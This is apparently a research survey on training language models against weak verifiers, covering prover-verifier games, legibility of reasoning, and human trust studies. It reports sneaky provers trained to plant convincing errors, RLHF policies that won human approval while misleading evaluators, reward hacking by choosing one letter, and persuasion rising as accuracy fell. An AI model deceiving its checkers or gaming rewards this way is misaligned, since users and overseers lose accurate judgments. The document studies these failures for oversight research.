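These attackers also needed more steps to fool verifiers from later rounds. After round 0, no attacker managed within 8,000 steps to fool a verifier with one hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with one thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues caution that the attacks were far from exhaustive.

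The sneaky prover's mistakes became more localised. In an early round, one of its solutions discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" instead of calculating how many glasses were left. A round-3 solution about painting three rooms was sound except that it divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, which rounded up to four gallons of paint instead of three. But not every flaw became subtle, as another round-3 solution included the claim that November has 11 days.

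GPT-4 rated short portions of these solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest rating stayed very low, which is consistent with mostly sound work containing one bad step. People caught a comparatively high share of the sneaky solutions, but that share fell in later rounds. The human results come from the flawed pilot, in which participants saw the later rounds last, so tiredness might explain the fall.

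*SPC* (2025) also trains a model to plant errors, but its goal is a better critic, not more legible solutions. Its "sneaky generator" replaces a correct step in a solution with a wrong one. To confirm that the planted step is wrong, a language model completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the planted one. The pair counts only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the planted step never does.

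Hammond and Adam-Day warn that prover-verifier games involve training a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill could be used to manipulate people.

### Rewarding the verifier's score alone

The game combines a weak verifier, repeated retraining on the prover's mistakes, two roles, and a reward that depends on correctness. To test whether the roles and the correctness reward matter, Kirchner and colleagues ran a version without them. The prover had a single role and maximised the verifier's score, as a policy does in ordinary training against a reward model. When the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, the researchers stopped the round and added correct and incorrect solutions from every stage of it to the verifier's training data.

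The verifier became somewhat more robust. Over successive rounds, the prover generally took longer before its score rose at the expense of accuracy. Verifiers with about 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute benefited most, while smaller and equal-sized ones benefited less. The verifiers also became better at picking a correct solution from a balanced set, but their robustness to attackers trained with the game's other rewards improved only some of the time.

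In this version, the weak verifier learned from the prover's exploits and became harder to fool, but people showed no significant improvement in judging the solutions across three rounds. The gains in the main experiment therefore can't be credited to the weak verifier alone. This matters for ordinary training, where policies often maximise a verifier's score without a separate reward for correctness.

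The negative result is tentative. It comes from the same ten-person pilot, in which practice or fatigue could have hidden a real change. The verifier was about one thousandth of the prover's size, and at that size this version's robustness sometimes regressed. Because the researchers removed the roles and the correctness reward together, the experiment can't show which of them helped people in the main study.

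### When the two roles develop different styles

The choice of reward also affects what the verifier learns. The gated reward satisfies the theorem's conditions better than the relative one, but it worked less well. Under it, the sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers and only slowly learned to make them convincing. The table suggests this happened because any wrong solution earns a sneaky prover more than any correct one under the gated reward, so it first learns to get the answer wrong. Under the relative reward, an unconvincing wrong solution earns less than solution B, which is correct and fairly convincing.

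With the gated reward, the sneaky prover didn't consistently need more steps to fool the verifier in later rounds, and between rounds 1 and 3 it needed fewer. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had developed distinct styles. Since helpful solutions were mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly incorrect, a verifier could use style to judge correctness without checking the mathematics. Anil and colleagues had warned about this kind of shortcut.

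To look for such a difference, they trained a very small model to identify which role had written a solution. They scored it by how often it ranked a random pair of solutions, one from each role, in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. With the relative reward, the score approached 1 by the end of the first round but stayed close to 0.5 throughout the last one. With the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

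This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the rewards also differ in other ways and the researchers may not have found the best settings for the gated reward. They didn't test solutions from training with that reward on people.

### The legibility tax

Training for checkability produces lower accuracy than training for correctness alone, and Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies in the OpenAI experiment at 60% with the game and 80% with correctness-only training. If the game kept half of the gain from correctness-only training, the starting model's accuracy must have been near 40%.

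Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may exaggerate the legibility tax. Their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, so pressure to write clearly may have interfered with solving the problem. They also note that stopping correctness-only training earlier would have produced less accurate but more legible solutions. They know of no principled way to choose when to stop, and their study leaves open how early stopping would compare with the game. For future work, they propose letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn the result into a readable argument.

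#### A translator for a fixed solver

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's rough work. In its faithful role, it rewrites the work as a clear solution with the same answer. In its sneaky role, it also receives the correct answer and has to write an argument for a different answer. A verifier learns to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions, much as in the older game.

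This required a new definition of completeness. The OpenAI version requires the prover to be right on every problem, while Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translator's solution whenever its answer is correct. A model can then fail some problems and still be fully checkable on the rest. They prove that, at an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first, the translator is faithful to the solver and both completeness and soundness hold.

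The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. After eight rounds, the researchers measured accuracy on 1,024 school problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, so the tax nearly disappeared. But the design nearly guarantees this agreement, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the new solutions easier to check. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured.

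The paper's own example raises doubts about whether the training makes solutions easier to check. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. Before training, the translator's solution was wordy but ended with 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the translator stated the 42, calculated the 126, and gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The trained sneaky translator wrote nearly the same two steps and gave the answer as 126. The correct and incorrect solutions differ little apart from the final line, and a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which is right.

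The reward may be partly responsible, because it favours some persuasiveness even when the solver is wrong. In that case, a faithful translation that is less convincing than average always gets −2. A more convincing one loses points equal to its relative score, which should discourage persuasive writing in support of wrong answers. But with four translations per problem, that score can't exceed about 1.7, so the more convincing translations still lose less.

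The 22.3% for the older game isn't a good estimate of the tax either. Kim and Lee used different models and a different training algorithm, gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, and ended the run at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Their verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, a much smaller gap than the differences in compute that worked for Kirchner and colleagues. Kim and Lee also suggest that the older game did poorly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its solution. Their translator could draw on the solver's finished work.

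### Letting a weaker model finish the work

A weaker model can also help without acting as an opponent. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and had a smaller model continue it. They rewarded the first model heavily if the smaller model reached the right answer, and much less if the first model's own answer was right.

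Rewarding a model for reasoning that another model can use sometimes reduces accuracy, but not always. Compared with training on correctness alone, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0% on competition problems and from 89.4% to 92.0% on school problems. But it lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on the competition problems from 50.0% to 45.0%.

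The experiment didn't measure checkability. It had no sneaky prover, and reasoning that helps a smaller model continue a solution may not help it detect a mistake. The reward could even favour stating the answer early, which would help the smaller model finish without making the argument easier to check.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used a similar test to compare existing models. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models and gave two small models progressively longer openings from them. A reasoning model scored well if the small models often reached the right answer from its unfinished reasoning.

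More accurate models tended to score lower on this measure, with a rank correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but came 11th. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were clear exceptions, coming first and third despite being among the four most accurate. Both wrote at length, and longer reasoning generally helped the small models more, but the negative correlation with accuracy remained after the researchers controlled for length.

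Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether complete pieces of reasoning were correct. On mathematics, the weak models' warnings were more often justified when the reasoning came from a model that had scored well on the first test. With one weak model, the rank correlation was 0.90 for errors the researchers inserted. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the weak models lacked the facts needed to check the claims.

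On problems that every model had solved, three commonly used reward models barely distinguished between reasoning that helped the small models and reasoning that didn't. Ordinary training against such rewards would therefore do little to encourage this kind of legibility. The study didn't train any model to improve its legibility score, so it can't show whether such training would make errors easier to catch. It also didn't include human readers.

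## When a form that suits a weak verifier also suits people

Training against a weak verifier has made some outputs worse for people and others better. An OCR reward filled pictures with huge lettering, and people liked them less. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a prover to satisfy a small verifier, and people found its solutions easier to check. The researchers were surprised that legibility to a small model carried over to people.

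The argument for expecting this transfer has three premises:

1. The verifier's limits resemble a person's, so a form that helps one also helps the other.
2. The verifier's approval keeps tracking correctness while the policy trains to win it.
3. Researchers have measured the gain in human checking.

### Whether the limits match

A person checking a solution gets tired, skips lines and forgets what a symbol meant two pages earlier. The theory behind prover-verifier games doesn't account for these lapses. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), classical interactive proofs model the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. A small language model differs from both the person and the algorithm, since it reads every line but may get the arithmetic wrong.

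Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, compared how people and models judged the same 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. Nineteen undergraduates judged some answers with the model's written justification and others without it, and three inexpensive language models judged all 40 both ways.

| Who judged | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, with justification |
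|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Models, answering at once | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Models, reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |

The justifications made a large difference to the models that answered at once but none to the students, who could mostly work out the problems themselves. A developer who trained a policy to raise those models' accuracy could therefore report a large improvement without helping students.

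The mismatch shrank when the models reasoned before judging. Their agreement with the students on bare answers rose from 0.07 to 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can therefore stand in for people moderately well if it is about as good at the task as they are. A very weak verifier may not meet that condition. Kim and Lee first tried a verifier with half a billion parameters and saw only limited improvement in their translator's writing.

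Some formats that help people check a solution, such as diagrams, would earn a policy no reward from a small model that reads only plain text. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 people solutions to school mathematics problems, either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive layouts. With text, people were 73.5% accurate and took 64.7 seconds per question. With an interactive diagram that linked each step to the next, they were 85.6% accurate and took 57.9 seconds. Since 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained a planted error, the result mostly reflects how well people spotted mistakes, and the diagram may also have led them to reject more of the correct solutions.

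Restyling helped the model raters in Zhu and colleagues' experiments much less. Numbered steps and simpler language made their judgments of school mathematics slightly worse. Their judgments improved when the rewriting added information by comparing a solution with other attempts at the same problem and flagging disagreements.

### Reasoning that weaker models can use

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether two small models, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B, could finish reasoning begun by stronger models. They started with 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and kept only those that the stronger models had solved. They then lengthened the opening of the stronger model's reasoning three sentences at a time.

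The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the small model's accuracy at finishing the solution, averaged over the length of the reasoning. If a small model can finish a 30-sentence solution when it takes over at the 15th sentence or later, but not earlier, the solution scores about 0.6.

A model could score well by giving away the answer in its first sentence, so a second score measures how evenly the help arrives:

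evenness = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log 50

Here h(x) is the share of solutions for which the small model first succeeds at point x, and the sum runs over 50 equally spaced points. The score is 0 if the first success always comes at the same point and 1 if it is equally likely at every point.

The table lists the models in order of accuracy. The other columns are ranks, with 1 for the most helpful, the most even and the shortest reasoning.

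| Model | Accuracy | Help to small models | Evenness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 9 | 7 |
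| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The reported correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and help has a narrow margin of error, from −0.42 to −0.36, probably because of the large number of reasoning samples rather than the number of models. The overall ranks in the table give a correlation of only about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with 12 models. The study is therefore weak evidence that more accurate models are generally less legible, though it shows that the most accurate model can be among the least helpful.

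The pattern for length is clearer, with a correlation of 0.68 between length and help. The four most helpful models all rank ninth or lower for brevity. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens and Gemma-3-12B averaged 686. Still, the helpfulness ranking stayed similar when the researchers adjusted for length or excluded every opening that contained the answer.

The two small models ranked the 12 writers in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Weak readers don't always agree this well. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) gave reasoning from four models to seven others with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The readers hardly agreed on whose sound reasoning helped most (a rank correlation of 0.13), perhaps because the four writers helped almost equally. They agreed much more on whose deliberately corrupted reasoning misled them most (0.60).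 That is encouraging for transfer, since a verifier mainly needs to resist bad arguments. But the prompt instructed the readers to use the reasoning supplied, so some of them may have followed that instruction without finding the reasoning convincing.

Helping a small model finish a solution is different from helping it find a mistake. Roytburg and colleagues had small models look for faulty reasoning and scored them with F1, which combines the share of warnings that were justified with the share of errors caught. On mathematics, the small models scored 0.93 on errors planted in Kimi-K2-Thinking's reasoning and 0.80 on its natural mistakes. For GPT-OSS-120B, the scores were 0.83 and 0.47. On the law school puzzles, the small models raised fewer false alarms about reasoning from more helpful models but caught no more of the errors.

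### What people make of reasoning traces

DeepSeek-R1 came third for helping small models, but people found its reasoning hard to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate reasoning for questions about which events overlapped in time. Each person rated one of four kinds of text from 1 to 5.

| Text | Could follow each step | Mental demand |
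|---|---|---|
| R1's raw reasoning | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of it | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct reasoning generated by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The raw reasoning was nevertheless the best training material for three of the four smaller models tested. The program's reasoning, which people liked best, was among the worst.

This is the most direct challenge to the first premise, but the two studies don't compare the same things. Bhambri and colleagues compared R1's raw reasoning with tidier texts, while Roytburg and colleagues compared it with other models' raw reasoning, which people might find even harder to read. Still, the length that gives a small model more to work with may be one reason people find the reasoning tiring. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants described being overloaded by long reasoning and getting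 lost when a model corrected itself or jumped ahead. They wanted shorter versions with the assumptions and turning points highlighted.

People can also misunderstand reasoning that seems readable. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked 80 people to read a model's reasoning and pick which of four earlier sentences a later one depended on. The researchers had found the correct answer by deleting each earlier sentence in turn and having the model write the later one again. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Readers can check a solution without knowing which sentences influenced the model, since 5 × 9 is 45 whatever part that line played in the model's processing. But a reader who finds the reasoning clear has checked only the written argument, not how the model produced it.

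Ratings of clarity also don't show whether a text helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates who mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves, and half the answers were wrong. The acceptance rates below follow from the accuracy and recall in the paper.

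| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| R1's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the reasoning persuades people without informing them. Their figures support a slightly more favorable view, because R1's reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. But each percentage is based on fewer than 100 judgments, and people who read the reasoning still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Only the arguments for and against an answer lowered that share noticeably, and an ordinary reward for convincing a verifier would not lead a policy to argue against its own answer.

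### Whether approval tracks correctness

Even a verifier with human limits can come to approve of the wrong things once a policy is trained for its approval. Zhu and colleagues saw signs of this when they followed an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model through its training. They examined wrong answers that model raters had accepted without seeing a justification, all to school mathematics problems. Reading the justification led the raters to reject 71.7% of these answers before preference training, but only 60.2% afterwards. One likely reason is that preference training made the wrong solutions more fluent too.

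The full prover-verifier game addresses this problem by rewarding correctness separately and retraining the verifier on solutions that fooled it. Both safeguards are incomplete. In OpenAI's version, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if the argument is not. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) measured how often a model trained only on valid solutions to school mathematics problems reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of that reasoning passed every check of form and arithmetic, and failed only when the researchers compared the steps with how the quantities in the problem depend on one another.

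The game would label such solutions correct and train the verifier to accept them. This doesn't harm someone who needs only the answer, but a student could learn a bad method from them.

The retraining covers only the tricks that the sneaky prover finds. But the verifiers also became harder for separately trained attackers to fool, so the second premise has some support when both safeguards are in place and very little without them.

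### What researchers have measured in people

The evidence for the third premise comes mostly from Kirchner and colleagues' larger human study. Its balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions largely rules out the possibility that the later solutions simply looked more convincing, because accepting more of both kinds would have left people's accuracy unchanged.

A more serious limitation is that all the solutions in that study came from provers trying to be right, so people became better at catching honest mistakes. Deceptive solutions appeared only in the flawed pilot, where people caught fewer of them in later rounds. The gain was also measured on a single set of school mathematics problems, and it only returned legibility to the starting model's level, though the prover had become more accurate.

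### The cases side by side

The table compares these results with the other cases of training against a verifier. Its example of padded explanations is the medical answers produced by training on rubrics.

| Case | What the verifier misses | Correctness rewarded separately? | Verifier retrained against deception? | What happened to human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-trained images | The scene around the words | No | No | Liked the pictures less |
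| Judge-pleasing formatting | Whether the content is true | No | No | Unmeasured |
| Padded explanations | False or needless additions | No | No | Unmeasured |
| Score-only training | Flaws a small model can't detect | No | Partly, on the prover's exploits | No significant change, in a flawed pilot |
| Full prover-verifier game | Flaws the sneaky prover hasn't yet exposed | Yes | Yes | Checked solutions faster and more accurately |
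| Formal proof | Whether the formal statement matches the question | The checker settles it, given the statement | No | Unmeasured |

People clearly gained in only one case, which has a "yes" in both middle columns. The image result is also well supported, both by the votes that Wang and colleagues collected and by *GRPO-Guard* (2025), which describes lettering that kept growing under an OCR reward until the scenes lost richness and variety.

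But this pattern does not come from a controlled comparison. The cases differ in medium, task, model and reader, and three of the six have no human results.

Kirchner and colleagues' experiments come closest to isolating the causes because they share a task and a model family, but several other things differ between them. A cleaner test would introduce one change at a time and show all the solutions to the same readers.

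### Three imaginary verifiers

The argument is easier to test on verifiers whose limits are known exactly, such as a hypothetical one that never registers the word "not". A helpful prover that writes "9 is not prime" scores lower, so it learns to write "9 is composite", which suits people just as well. A sneaky prover can write "7 is not prime" and be approved, but anyone who reads the line will see the mistake. Retraining the verifier can't fix this, because it is unable to register the word. People learn nothing from this training, but they are in danger only if they rely on the score without reading the output. The OCR program resembles this verifier when it rejects slanted words that people can read easily.

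A verifier could have exactly a novice's limits, following one step of arithmetic at a time and forgetting anything more than ten lines back. A helpful prover would learn to take short steps and restate each quantity before using it, which would help novices but might bore an expert. But because the limits are the same, any false step that gets past this verifier would also get past a novice. Ordinary training against it could therefore be more dangerous to novices than training against the verifier that misses "not".

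Retraining helps the verifier catch these tricks, but it doesn't help the novice. After several rounds, the verifier may catch errors that the novice still misses, so their limits no longer match. This would fit the pilot's finding that people caught fewer deceptive solutions in later rounds, even as the verifiers became harder to fool. Novices might need to study the same failed tricks that the verifier trained on.

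A third verifier can check ten thousand lines of arithmetic without a mistake, but can't tell whether an equation describes the situation in the question. Training against it would push a policy toward very long calculations, with the errors concentrated in the set-up. Most language-model verifiers probably have a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. People are good at checking the set-up, but they would have to find it among the ten thousand lines. A developer could let the verifier check the calculation and show people only the set-up, as a reader of a formal proof checks the statement and leaves the steps to the machine. If people have to follow the whole argument, the developer could instead limit its length, since people need that limit even though the verifier doesn't.

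## What outputs shaped by a verifier do to trust

People who receive a model's answer rarely know which verifier shaped it, but they still have to decide whether to rely on it. Their trust is warranted when their reliance matches the answer's chance of being right. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a paper on trust questionnaires, calls this calibrated trust, and calls the mismatches over-reliance and under-reliance. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is stricter, requiring that the system's trustworthiness cause the trust. By that definition, a reader who believes a correct answer because of its neat headings is only lucky, and would be misled by a wrong answer formatted the same way.

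People can trust an answer, the explanation that comes with it, or the score that ranked the model above other models. Evidence for one of these may not support the others. A correct answer can come with an invalid argument, and a model can rank highly because the layout of its answers raises the judge's scores.

### How approval can rise and become less useful

In this invented example, readers accept or reject a model's answers before and after training:

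| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 65% |
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20% | 45% |
| All answers accepted | 62% | 78% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 87% | 80% |

Before training, readers accept 54 correct answers and 8 wrong ones out of every 100. Afterwards they accept about 62 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, so about half of the additional answers they accept are wrong. A developer who tracks accuracy and approval would see both improve, although readers now act on twice as many wrong answers.

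When a reader accepts an answer, the odds that it is right are multiplied by the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the rate for wrong ones. Training lowers that ratio from 90/20 = 4.5 to 95/45, or about 2.1. The trained model would have needed about 76% accuracy for its accepted answers to be as reliable as before. But readers also reject fewer correct answers, about 3 per 100 instead of 6, so whether the trained model is still an improvement depends on how harmful errors are.

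### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured these rates with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually with a reward model. The study used 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old.

In the first task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and did not tell the evaluators whether an output came from the original or the trained model.

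The question-answering model trained against either a general reward model, based on votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, or one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments. Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
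| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so a change in the difficulty of the missed questions can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and after training they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

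In a programming pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex structure, which made them harder to read. The verifier had the same limits as the evaluators, so it let through errors they would miss. A model trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

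#### Criticism and later results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on the question-answering half of the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the study's code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model received none of the story. When they re-ran the original set-up, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

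Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell to near chance but the hacking did not return, so the missing text can't fully explain the hacking. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human study.

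*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that popular training software often truncates text, and that hiding the story imitates people who have no time to check a long source. Even if that is right, a reward model without the story is an extremely weak verifier, because it can't see the evidence that would settle the question. The result is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary preference training misleads people. It is better evidence of what can happen when the verifier can't check the facts, since the arguments this reward model rewarded convinced people who had the story.

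The programming result seems more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have led to denser programs. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

Other experiments have found that models can win more approval or become more persuasive while becoming less truthful. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a set of marketplace conversations, it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and technically true but misleading statements. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models with 76,977 participants and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%,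 and prompting raised it by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. Some of the models were trained specifically to persuade, so the study doesn't replicate Wen and colleagues' claim that the effect arises unintentionally.

### What makes readers confident

A longer explanation can by itself make people more confident in a model's answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Some saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", while others saw a short or long explanation. Confidence increased with each step up in length. Discernment was the probability that a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. It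 was 0.57 with the single sentence and 0.54 with the long explanation.

The models' own probabilities discriminated much better, at about 0.75 to 0.78. Readers' discernment improved when the researchers kept only the ratings for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, and the models are old, but it suggests that an honest "I am not sure" helps readers more than another paragraph of argument. Training against a verifier that marks down hedging would teach models to stop admitting uncertainty.

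A confident tone has a different effect. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an image and one piece of a model's reasoning about a moral situation. The reasoning was either sound or contained one planted error.

| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| With a missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
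| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| With an invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Compared with neutral wording, words such as "definitely" and "obvious" cut the odds that people reported an error by about 39%. These words had almost no effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system, so a survey of trust would have missed the drop in error reports. Trust was closely correlated with agreement with the model's conclusion (a correlation of 0.82). Errors are harder to establish in moral questions than in arithmetic, and tone may matter less where readers can calculate the answer.

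Sources helped more than explanations in a test of hard factual questions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The table shows how often people submitted the same answer as the model. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the share of those answers that were right.

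| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 46% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 49% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51% |

People accepted the wrong answers so often partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers, while links alone lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points. Adding an explanation to the links cancelled most of that benefit. People opened a link only about a quarter of the time, so some of the effect may come from what they infer about an answer when they see links, rather than from what they read there.

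Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Before training, explanations from Wen and colleagues' model often began by supporting one choice and ended by supporting the other. Training made them more consistent. Training for approval can therefore remove faults that readers notice while leaving omissions they miss. Evidence on visual structure is more limited. Zhou and colleagues' interactive diagrams helped people find errors, but headings and bullet points, unlike those diagrams, don't show how steps connect.

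Two smaller results fit the general pattern. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), people who received explanatory data and a model-written narrative showed no statistically significant gain in accuracy over people who received neither. Their mean confidence when wrong was higher, at 3.90 against 3.46, though most of the overall rise in confidence came with the data rather than the narrative. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), readers rated the accuracy of correct chatbot answers at 3.78 and of incorrect ones at 3.63. The difference is statistically reliable but too small to help much in deciding what to believe.

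### Judges that make the same mistakes

A panel of judges is more reliable than a single reader only if the judges make different errors. Suppose two judges each accept 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, like the readers before training in the invented example. If their errors are independent, an answer that both accept is right 97% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, the figure is 87%, the same as with one judge.

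Real panels fall between these cases. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that n judges are worth is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

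All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of them. If judges of the same accuracy had made independent errors, they would have been right on more than 99.9% of the items they all agreed on. The panel did no better than its best member. Human annotators' errors were more independent, making them worth 5.8 independent votes on the same items. Some of these items are ambiguous, so a few of the judges' errors may be defensible readings, but the panel was worth only 2.0 independent votes on a separate test of preferences between responses.

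More accurate judges may share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 pairs of responses:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
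| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Those six and the five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. The three leading models made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Adding weaker models to the six leading ones doubled the panel's effective votes, a measure of how much separate evidence it provides. The three-judge panel still had the highest accuracy on this dataset, but the mixed panel did best on a second one. A developer therefore has to weigh the amount of separate evidence against its quality.

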